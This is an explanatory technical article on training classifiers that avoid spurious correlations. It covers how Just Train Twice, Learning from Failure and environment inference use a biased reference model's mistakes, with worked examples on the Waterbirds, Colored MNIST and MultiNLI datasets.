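# Using a biased model's errors to decide which features are spurious

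## What problem do these methods solve, and what is the basic idea?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. It learns patterns in the training data that predict the label, including some that exist only because of how the data was collected. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe two medical examples. A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals, which had different rates of pneumonia. Other networks predicted cancer from the staining pattern of a particular scanner or laboratory. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on one can do very well on test data from the same source but fail on data where the pattern doesn't hold.

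One family of training methods tries to prevent this without anyone having to specify the misleading pattern. These methods train a first model, collect the examples it gets wrong, and train a second model to do well on those. The reason this might work is easiest to see in the field's standard example, where the misleading pattern is known beforehand.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study models that classify a picture by its background instead of the object in it. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds, which are all the other species in the collection. In the training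 set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a bird against the wrong background, and only 56 of those are waterbirds on land.

The bird is the core feature, the one the designers want the model to use to predict the label. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but which the designers don't want the model to use. The pixels alone don't determine which feature is core, since the roles would be reversed if the task were to sort photographs by habitat.

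A group is all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background matches the bird in the majority groups and conflicts with it in the minority groups. Some papers call examples from these groups "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" instead. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) lists the group sizes, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measures how well an ordinarily trained network performs on test images from each group.

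| Group | Kind | Training images | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 72.6% |

### Why average accuracy hides the problem

"Ordinarily trained" here means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which from here on is simply standard training. It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label:

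average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Training weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of what the network is trained to get right. The average accuracy that researchers usually report also weights every image equally. The network in the table scores 97.3% on average because landbirds on land account for 73% of that average. If it had misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would still have been about 96.5%.

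The usual remedy is to also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. For this network it is 72.6%. The standard model that Sagawa and colleagues had trained earlier had the same average accuracy, 97.3%, but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. Much of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues chose their training settings with worst-group accuracy in mind.

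Average accuracies on Waterbirds can differ between papers because papers compute them differently. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. The 97.3% figures weight the groups by their training proportions. Kumar reports a plain average over the test images, which is 85.8% for a standard model with a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Weighted by training proportions, that model would also average about 97%.

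The gap also appears in models that were not trained on these 4,795 pictures. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, scores 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group without any Waterbirds training, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, since superseded, on questions about pictures that contain a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. Every model scored at least 30 points lower on these than on ordinary questions. Some of that drop is due to how the team chose the cues, since they started from one model's errors and kept only cues that had misled at least one of three models. But the drop also appears in models that were not used in the selection.

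If the trouble is that standard training minimises an average, an obvious fix is to minimise something else. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y), summing over the n_g examples in g

Now the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the waterbirds have the higher loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that the new objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image. Once it does, the loss is near zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9% test accuracy on the worst group. When they stopped training after one epoch (a single pass through the data), it reached 86.0%. With strong regularisation, which keeps a network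 from fitting its training data perfectly, and a further adjustment in favour of small groups, it reached 91.4%, with an average accuracy of 93.5%. Compared with the standard model in the table, worst-group accuracy is almost 19 points higher and average accuracy is about 4 points lower.

### What group labels cost

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Waterbirds comes with these labels because the people who made the dataset chose the backgrounds, but elsewhere someone has to produce them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, which can learn to associate the mere mention of certain religions or races with toxicity. To define the groups, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity mentioned in each comment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that privacy limits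 can also make such labels unavailable.

The deeper difficulty, I would argue on the sources' behalf, comes before the annotation starts.

People can label images by a spurious feature, such as the background of a photo or the hospital marker on a chest X-ray, only after someone has noticed that the feature matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying spurious correlations and defining groups to match may be hard in real applications. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that human annotators can miss some cues, such as low-level image patterns that people do not perceive.

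### Train, collect the mistakes, train again

The alternative is to let a model's mistakes stand in for the missing labels:

1. Train a first model, the reference model, on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training examples and collect the ones it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Treat the error set as if it were the minority groups.
4. Train a second model that has to do well on the error set too.

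Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure give more weight in the second round of training to examples the first model got wrong, while environment inference splits the data in two and looks for features that work equally well in both parts. All of these methods implicitly treat whatever the first model relies on as spurious.

A reference model that could detect only whether the background is land or water would do best by predicting "landbird" on land and "waterbird" on water. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds, and of the 1,241 with a water background, 1,057 show waterbirds. The model would therefore be right on 4,555 images, or 95% of the training set. It would be wrong on the other 240, which are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. These errors are all the images in the two minority groups and no others, so the model's worst-group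 accuracy would be zero.

The error set and the ordinary labels together recover all four groups without any background labels. For example, a landbird in the error set must be a landbird on water. Group DRO could then use these groups just as it uses human-annotated ones. Creager and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most exposes its reliance on that feature separates the examples where feature and label agree from those where they disagree.

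Simple reweighting would also work here. Counting each of the 240 mistakes 19 times gives landbirds on water the weight of 3,496 images, against 3,498 for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land get the weight of 1,064 images, against 1,057 for waterbirds on water. The background then carries almost no information about the label, while the bird carries as much as before, so a second model trained with these weights should learn to use the bird.

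### Three conditions

All of this depends on the imaginary model's being blind to birds. For a real reference model to serve as well, three things must hold:

1. It relies on the spurious feature.
2. It relies on little else, and above all not on the core feature.
3. It makes mistakes for no other reason.

*Echoes* (2023) describes a good biased model as one that classifies the majority examples correctly and the minority examples wrongly. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) states that using a standard model as the reference succeeds if that model completely ignores the core feature. It calls this practice "rather fragile" because there is no principled way to check what such a model relies on.

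If the birds were so easy to recognise that the reference model relied on the bird from the start, it would misclassify the blurred and odd-looking birds, on either background. Giving those images extra weight would not specifically discourage reliance on the background.

A model that uses both bird and background causes a different problem. It correctly classifies the most obvious waterbirds on land, so the error set leaves them out even though they belong to a minority group. Longer training makes this worse. The standard models of Sagawa and colleagues eventually classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, which would leave the error set empty. They still did poorly on new minority images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggests this is because a large network can use the spurious feature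 for the majority and memorise the few exceptions. These methods therefore usually stop training the reference model early. After one epoch, a standard network was right on only 7.1% of its worst training group, close to the imaginary model's 0%.

But that same network was right on 86.2% of the training set, so it made about 660 mistakes. Most of these must have been on majority-group images, because the minority groups together have only 240 images.

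Even when the bird is hidden, most of a model's errors can still come from the majority groups. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports the accuracy of a trained Waterbirds model on test images with most of the bird masked out. It was 90.6% and 97.3% on the majority groups and 30.3% and 34.5% on the minority groups, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for. But the majority groups are so much larger that, at those rates, the training set would yield about 520 errors, with only about 165 on minority images.

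Wrong labels also cause mistakes, and Waterbirds contains some. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some background scenes already had other birds in them. With both faults corrected, standard training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the 60.0% published earlier. The corrections may not account for all of that gain, since Liu and colleagues got 72.6% from the uncorrected images with different training settings. Suppose a landbird in a forest is labeled "waterbird". The background-only model correctly classifies it as a landbird, but the image goes into the error set as a mistake, and the second model is then trained harder to classify it as a waterbird.

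## How do Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure turn mistakes into training weights?

Before Just Train Twice appeared, three teams in 2019 and 2020 used the mistakes of weak models to train robust ones for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. In MultiNLI, the usual training set, pairs of sentences that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment", and pairs with a word such as "never" tend to be labeled "contradiction". A model that has learned only the first cue will wrongly conclude that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president". The HANS test set contains 30,000 pairs with this kind of overlap, and in half of them the first sentence does not entail the second.

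Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used a weak model that ignores word order. They collected the 63,390 training examples, out of 392,703, that it never learned or learned and later got wrong again. Then they trained BERT, a much larger language model, on the full training set and afterwards on the collected examples alone. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS but fell from 84.4% to 83.1% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Extra training on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the choice of examples accounts for most of the gain.

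The other two teams kept all the examples and changed how much each one counts. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) made their reference model by training a copy of the main model on a small random subset of the data. One version of their method multiplies each example's loss in the second round by 1 − p, where p is the probability the reference model gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%. The same weighting had reached 69.2% with a reference model that researchers built by hand around the known cue, so accuracy was only 0.6 points lower without knowledge of the cue.

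Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead used a reference model too small to learn much more than the cues, with 4 million parameters against the main model's 110 million. They froze it, added its scores to those of the main model, and trained the main model to make the sums give the right labels. The main model has little to learn from examples the small model gets confidently right, because the sum is already correct, but it has to produce a score large enough to cancel the error when the small model is confidently wrong. Accuracy on HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4% for pairs without entailment but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% for pairs with entailment.

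### Learning from Failure

One way to keep a reference model from learning the core feature is to use a small network or a small sample. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) changes the loss function instead. It trains two networks, updating both on every batch of images. The first is the reference model, and its loss function is meant to make it more biased than standard training would. The second uses the ordinary loss but gives more weight to the images that the first fails on.

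The ordinary loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is again the probability given to the correct label. For the reference model, Nam and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, this becomes −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. What matters for training is the gradient, which determines how far each example moves the network's parameters. The gradient of −log p is −(1/p)·∇p, and the gradient of the generalised loss is −p^(q−1)·∇p, so the two differ by a factor of p^q:

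gradient of GCE = p^q · gradient of cross-entropy

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. An example at p = 0.95 then keeps 96% of its usual gradient, while an example at p = 0.05 keeps 12%.

The harder example still has more influence than the easy one, but the gap is smaller. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its correct class with a force of 1 − p, so the example at 0.05 pushes 19 times as hard as the one at 0.95. With the extra factor, it pushes about 2.4 times as hard. The change is bigger for examples that the network gets badly wrong. At p = 0.001, the push is 0.999 under cross-entropy but only about 0.008 under the generalised loss.

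Once the reference model has learned to predict "waterbird" from water, it assigns a lower probability to "landbird" for an image of a landbird on water. Under cross-entropy, this image would then produce an increasingly large gradient, while the majority images, already fitted, would produce very little. The network would eventually learn something about the bird or memorise the image. Under the generalised loss, the landbird image's gradient nearly vanishes, so the network can go on using the background.

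Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, had designed this loss for a different purpose, to make networks ignore wrong labels. A label to which the network assigns a very low probability may well be wrong. Setting q to 1 protects best against wrong labels, but it made training very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with the q = 1 loss peaked at 38.3% accuracy over 2,000 epochs, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They compromised on q = 0.7, and Nam and colleagues used the same value.

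Zhang and Sabuncu treated a low p as a reason to distrust the label. Nam and colleagues, who borrow from their work, instead treat it as a sign that the image belongs to a minority group, and have the second network concentrate on that image.

They do this with a weight that compares the losses of the two networks. Writing f_B for the reference model and f_D for the second model, the weight is

W = CE(f_B) / (CE(f_B) + CE(f_D))

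where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy of each network on the example. Suppose that early in training the reference model gives the correct label of a majority image a probability of 0.95, and the second model gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.051 and 0.511, so the weight is 0.051 / 0.562, or 0.09. For a minority image, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.4. The losses are then 2.996 and 0.916, and the weight is 0.77, more than eight times as large.

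Dividing by the sum of the losses makes the weight measure how hard an image is for the reference model relative to the second model. If both models give the correct label a probability p of 0.05, the image's weight is 0.5, whereas the 1 − p rule of Utama and colleagues would give it 0.95. Dividing by the sum also keeps an image's weight high after the second model has learned it. If the second model's probability for the minority image rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the weight rises from 0.77 to 0.97. Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each image's loss so that they fluctuate less.

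Learning from Failure first tests its method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that each have a usual colour. The digit is the core feature and the colour is spurious. In the hardest version, 99.5% of the training images have the usual colour. The test images contain every combination of digit and colour equally often, so a network that used only colour would be right 10% of the time. Standard training reached 35.3% accuracy, and the paper's method reached 63.4%. When 95% of the training images had the usual colour, the gain was smaller, from 77.6% to 85.4%.

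On the 99% version, the results depended heavily on the reference model's loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the reference model with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else, the second model scored 49.9%, no better than standard training (50.3%), while the full method scored 74.0%. The cross-entropy reference model had partly learned the digits. It was around 50% accurate on images with an unusual colour, while the model trained with the generalised loss was close to chance.

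They also tried replacing the weights with a rule from earlier work that masks the second model's predictions using the reference model's output. This gave 52.4%, and they concluded that weighting examples generally works better than altering predictions. That conclusion seems too broad, since adding the two models' scores worked well for Sanh and colleagues on HANS.

Colored MNIST is artificial, so Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions. The training photographs show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photographs show it elsewhere. Learning from Failure raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to predict hair colour, and the spurious feature was gender. Accuracy on the minority groups rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% that group DRO achieved using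 the gender labels.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure a year later. Just Train Twice has no special loss, and the two models are not trained at the same time:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way, but only for T epochs.
2. Collect its error set E, which does not change afterwards.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from E appears λ_up times and every other example appears once.
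4. Train the final model on this set in the standard way.

The last two steps amount to minimising

λ_up · (sum of ℓ over examples in E) + (sum of ℓ over all other examples)

With λ_up = 1, the final step is just standard training.

This is a much cruder way of turning mistakes into weights. Utama and colleagues would give two images with p = 0.45 and p = 0.55 similar weights, 0.55 and 0.45. Just Train Twice puts only the first in the error set. On Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues settled on λ_up = 100, the first image would count 100 times as much as the second, and as much as an image that the reference model got wrong with complete confidence.

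A factor of 100 is large compared with the 19 needed to balance the groups for the imaginary background-only model of the previous section. Judging by the figures that Liu and colleagues published, the Waterbirds error set must have contained about 257 of the 4,795 images. Repeated 100 times, those images make up roughly 85% of the images in each epoch of the final model's training. The factor was lower on the other datasets, at 50 for CelebA and 6 for each of the two language datasets.

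If T is too large, the network fits every training image and the error set is empty. Stopping too soon also hurts, presumably because a network that has learned very little makes mistakes of every kind. When Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, the final model did best on the worst group with T between 40 and 60.

Just Train Twice trains its reference model for T = 60 epochs on Waterbirds but only T = 1 on CelebA. The amounts of training differ less than the epoch counts because CelebA is much larger. One epoch of CelebA processes 162,770 images, while 60 epochs of Waterbirds process about 288,000, counting repeats. The number of epochs also means little without the other training settings. The Waterbirds reference model used a very small learning rate and strong regularisation, so it learned less in 60 epochs than a network with ordinary settings would.

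### Fixed and recomputed error sets

The error set in Just Train Twice comes from a model that is then thrown away. It might seem better to update the set as the final model improves, so that training always concentrates on what is still going wrong. An older method, CVaR DRO, does almost exactly this. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, and the method minimises

CVaR loss = the average of ℓ over the fraction α of training examples that currently have the highest loss

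CVaR is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the groups. If α matches the smallest group's share of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR loss, so lowering the CVaR loss also lowers an upper bound on the worst group's loss. But this bound can be far too high, because it covers every possible subset of that size, including a set of blurred birds that have nothing else in common.

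Liu and colleagues examined which images CVaR DRO trained on at different points. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which meant 959 images at a time. The share of these that were waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a fixed 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice. At some points, the 959 images included only about a fifth of all the waterbirds on land. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice.

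To test whether recomputing was to blame, they made a version of Just Train Twice that replaces the error set with the final model's current mistakes every K epochs. They retuned the other settings for each K.

| Error set on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed every 10 epochs | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| Recomputed every 20 epochs | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Recomputed every 30 epochs | 86.8% | 91.4% |
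| Recomputed every 50 epochs | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Never recomputed | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that holding the set fixed is critical. I think the table supports something weaker.

Frequent recomputing greatly hurts performance, but recomputing every 30 epochs makes no difference to the worst group, and recomputing every 50 epochs does slightly better than never recomputing.

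Liu and colleagues leave open why frequent changes to the error set hurt. One plausible explanation is that they undo the reweighting. Repeating the minority images makes the background a poor guide to the label in the reweighted data. Once the final model classifies those images correctly, a recomputed error set leaves them out, and they are no longer repeated. The background then predicts the label again, and the model can return to using it before the next update. Keeping the same set for 30 or 50 epochs gives the model longer to learn from the bird.

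Learning from Failure recomputes its weights at every step and still improves on standard training. This may be because the weights depend on a reference model that is trained to stay biased. A minority image that the second model has learned keeps a high weight for as long as the reference model fails on it. Liu and colleagues think that updating two networks jointly makes training less stable, and Just Train Twice, which is simpler, did better in their comparison.

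### The original results

That comparison covered four datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or not, and its spurious features are mentions of demographic groups. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
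|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

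Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training. Liu and colleagues report that it closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, the benchmark for what is achievable. That 75% is the average of 48% on MultiNLI, 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments.

CivilComments is the least informative of these. Liu and colleagues note that just balancing its toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO, so a method can succeed there without finding any groups. Without CivilComments, the average is 68%.

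Just Train Twice had an average accuracy 4.2 points below that of standard training. The drop was largest on CelebA, at 7.6 points. Group DRO dropped only 2.7 points there and had better worst-group accuracy, so most of Just Train Twice's drop on CelebA seems to come from having to guess the groups rather than from protecting the minority.

Every method in the table, including standard training, was tuned on a smaller validation set with group labels, so "without group labels" means only that the training set lacked them.

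### Comparison with newer methods

Papers from 2026 still use both methods as baselines, often copying the 2021 numbers, as *SAGE* (2026) does. Just Train Twice holds up reasonably well when others rerun it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% on Waterbirds, about three points below the original result, and 81.5% on CelebA, about the same as the original.

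But Just Train Twice is no longer among the best methods. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares it with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a standard network, using validation data balanced by group. DFR reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Its success suggests that a standard network has often learned to detect the core feature, and that the fault lies largely in how the last layer uses what the network detects. However, DFR trains on the validation set's group labels, whereas Just Train Twice uses them only to choose settings.

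*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its method, MARLA, also starts from the mistakes of a standard model. MARLA sets aside a fifth of the training data and weights each example there by an amount that grows exponentially with 1 − p. It uses these weights to find the few directions in the network's internal representation along which the badly classified examples vary most, then corrects the model's output along only those directions. The table includes the paper's results for automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples.

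| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | choosing settings | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| AFR | choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| MARLA | choosing settings | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| DFR | training the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | training the last layer and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |

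In *ProME* (bottom row), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to splitting the data with a separate reference model, because the split then reflects what that model learned and may not suit the main model. ProME instead splits the data by how clearly the main model, after brief standard training, places each example in its correct class. On Waterbirds, this gave 78.9% worst-group accuracy, against 69.0% for a split from a separate frozen model. But when group labels were available to retrain the last layer on group-balanced data, both versions reached between 90% and 91%, so the better split made little difference to the final result.

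The gap between older and newer methods is widest when there are no group labels at all, even for choosing settings. Gourabathina and colleagues tested Just Train Twice under this condition, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, barely above the 69.1% of standard training. On CelebA, it was 48.3%, below standard training's 57.6%. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 93.3% to 67.2% on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease.

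MARLA reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA under the same condition. A standard model's mistakes can therefore be enough to improve accuracy on the worst group considerably on these two datasets, although repeating the misclassified examples was not a reliable way to use those mistakes.

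## How does environment inference split the data?

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses the reference model to divide the training data in two, rather than to reweight examples. Invariant learning compares data from several sources and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Creager and colleagues designed EIIL because training data usually doesn't come divided in the way this comparison needs.

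### Learning from several environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with pictures of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, so a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. Grass looks like a good cue when the pictures are pooled, but keeping the countries separate reveals that its link to the label varies, while cows have the same shape in both. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys this information.

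Each source is an environment. Write Φ(x) for the features that a model extracts from an input x. The features are invariant if

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h that occurs in both environments, and for every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. With labels 0 and 1, E[y | …] is just the share of examples labelled 1. So if 70% of the inputs with a certain value of Φ have label 1 in one environment, 70% of those with that value must have label 1 in the others. A Φ that gives every input the same value can also pass this test while predicting nothing, so invariant learning has to keep the loss low as well. It also has to assume that some useful Φ passes, which *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) calls the standard premise of the field.

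The usual test is Arjovsky and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, which has two classes and two colours, unlike the ten-digit version that Nam and colleagues used. They label the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flip a quarter of the labels at random. They colour most images labelled 1 red and most images labelled 0 green. The share of exceptions depends on the environment. The digit's shape is again the core feature, and its colour is the spurious one.

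| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training, first half | 80% | 75% |
| Training, second half | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the training set, so a model trained the standard way learns to use colour and does worse than chance on the test images. A model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time everywhere, and no invariant model can do better.

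### The IRMv1 penalty

A network's output can take any value, so there are rarely enough examples with exactly the same Φ(x) to compare their labels directly. Arjovsky and colleagues instead require that a single classifier, applied to Φ(x), be the best possible one in every environment at once. Enforcing this exactly means solving several dependent minimisation problems jointly, as Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) note in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the final score, multiplies it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and checks whether a different w would have been better. It minimises

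Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is not zero in some environment, the loss there would fall if all scores were a little larger or smaller. In other words, the model is too timid or too confident in that environment.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces each image with two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, so that the penalty is easy to work out by hand. Shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(score − label)². The derivative is the average of (score − label) × score.

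On the pooled training data, the best model that uses only colour outputs +0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. An image whose colour agrees with its label contributes 0.7 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.21 to the derivative, and one whose colour disagrees contributes 0.7 × (0.7 + 1) = 1.19. The average is 0.07 in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, so the model is overconfident there, and −0.07 where colour is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident there. A model that outputs ±0.5 according to shape has a derivative of zero in both environments.

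The penalty on the colour model is tiny, though, because the two environments differ so little. The two squared derivatives add up to 0.0098, while the colour model's losses add up to 0.51 and the shape model's to 0.75. The weight λ has to be about 25 before the shape model has the lower total.

IRMv1 can also fail to find the invariant model. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, shape is right 90% of the time in both environments, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The penalty checks only one number per environment, a derivative, and some mixtures of shape and colour make it exactly zero in both. Of these mixtures, the one with the lowest training loss has a loss of 0.38 when colour is right only 10% of the time, compared with 0.28 for standard training and 0.18 for the invariant model.

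### Choosing the split

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the data into environments. A random division is useless because both parts follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one is looking for.

EIIL looks for the division under which a standard model appears least invariant. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describes this as exploiting the tendency of standard training to learn spurious features. The procedure is:

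1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. The probability that it belongs to environment 2 is 1 − qᵢ. The numbers start out random.
3. Adjust all the qᵢ by gradient steps to make the frozen model's invariance penalty as large as possible.
4. Assign each example to an environment at random with these probabilities.
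5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using either IRMv1 or group DRO.

In the third step, the loss for environment e counts each example in proportion to its probability of belonging there:

R̃ᵉ = (1/N) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, qᵢ(1) = qᵢ and qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ. The quantity to maximise is the size of the derivative of R̃ᵉ with respect to w at w = 1, added up over the two environments. Training with IRMv1 changes the model to make the penalty small for a given split, whereas environment inference changes the split to make the penalty large for a given model. Because the qᵢ are probabilities and not yes-or-no assignments, ordinary gradient methods can adjust them.

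For the colour model, each correct prediction contributes −0.21 to the derivative and each mistake contributes 1.19. These contributions cancel over the whole training set, since 85 × 0.21 equals 15 × 1.19, and they nearly cancel in any random half of it. Both environments' derivatives are as large as possible in magnitude only when one environment contains all the correct predictions and the other contains all the mistakes. The quantity being maximised is then 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the environments that come with the dataset.

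The same reasoning applies to any two-class model that produces a single score and uses the cross-entropy loss. Scaling up every score lowers the loss on each correct prediction and raises it on each mistake, so the two kinds of example always make contributions of opposite sign. The best possible split therefore separates the reference model's correct predictions from its mistakes, which are exactly the error set of Just Train Twice. In practice the search may not fully reach this split, since examples with very small contributions barely affect the total.

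Other work on inferring environments uses different criteria. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) chooses the assignments that minimize the training objective, whereas EIIL chooses those that maximize its penalty. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups examples by similarity, using a standard clustering algorithm. Grouping by similarity doesn't necessarily put the examples on which a spurious feature fails together. When Creager and colleagues tried a method that clusters examples separately within each label, it reached only 12.8% on the Colored MNIST test set. They suggest that it failed because the most useful environments in that dataset contain both labels.

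### The binned version

Adjusting one number per example takes a long time on a large dataset, so Creager and colleagues also describe a faster method. It sorts the training examples into bins by the reference model's score, so that all examples in a bin have nearly the same Φ(x). Within each bin, it puts the examples labelled 1 in one environment and those labelled 0 in the other. The share labelled 1 is then 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, which violates the invariance condition as much as possible within that bin.

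This does not determine how to combine the bins. A very confident reference model fills only two of them, one with the examples it classifies as 1 and one with those it classifies as 0. In each bin, the examples whose label matches the predicted class are correct predictions and the rest are mistakes. One can join the correct predictions from both bins, which splits the data into correct predictions and mistakes, or join the examples with the same label, which splits the data by label.

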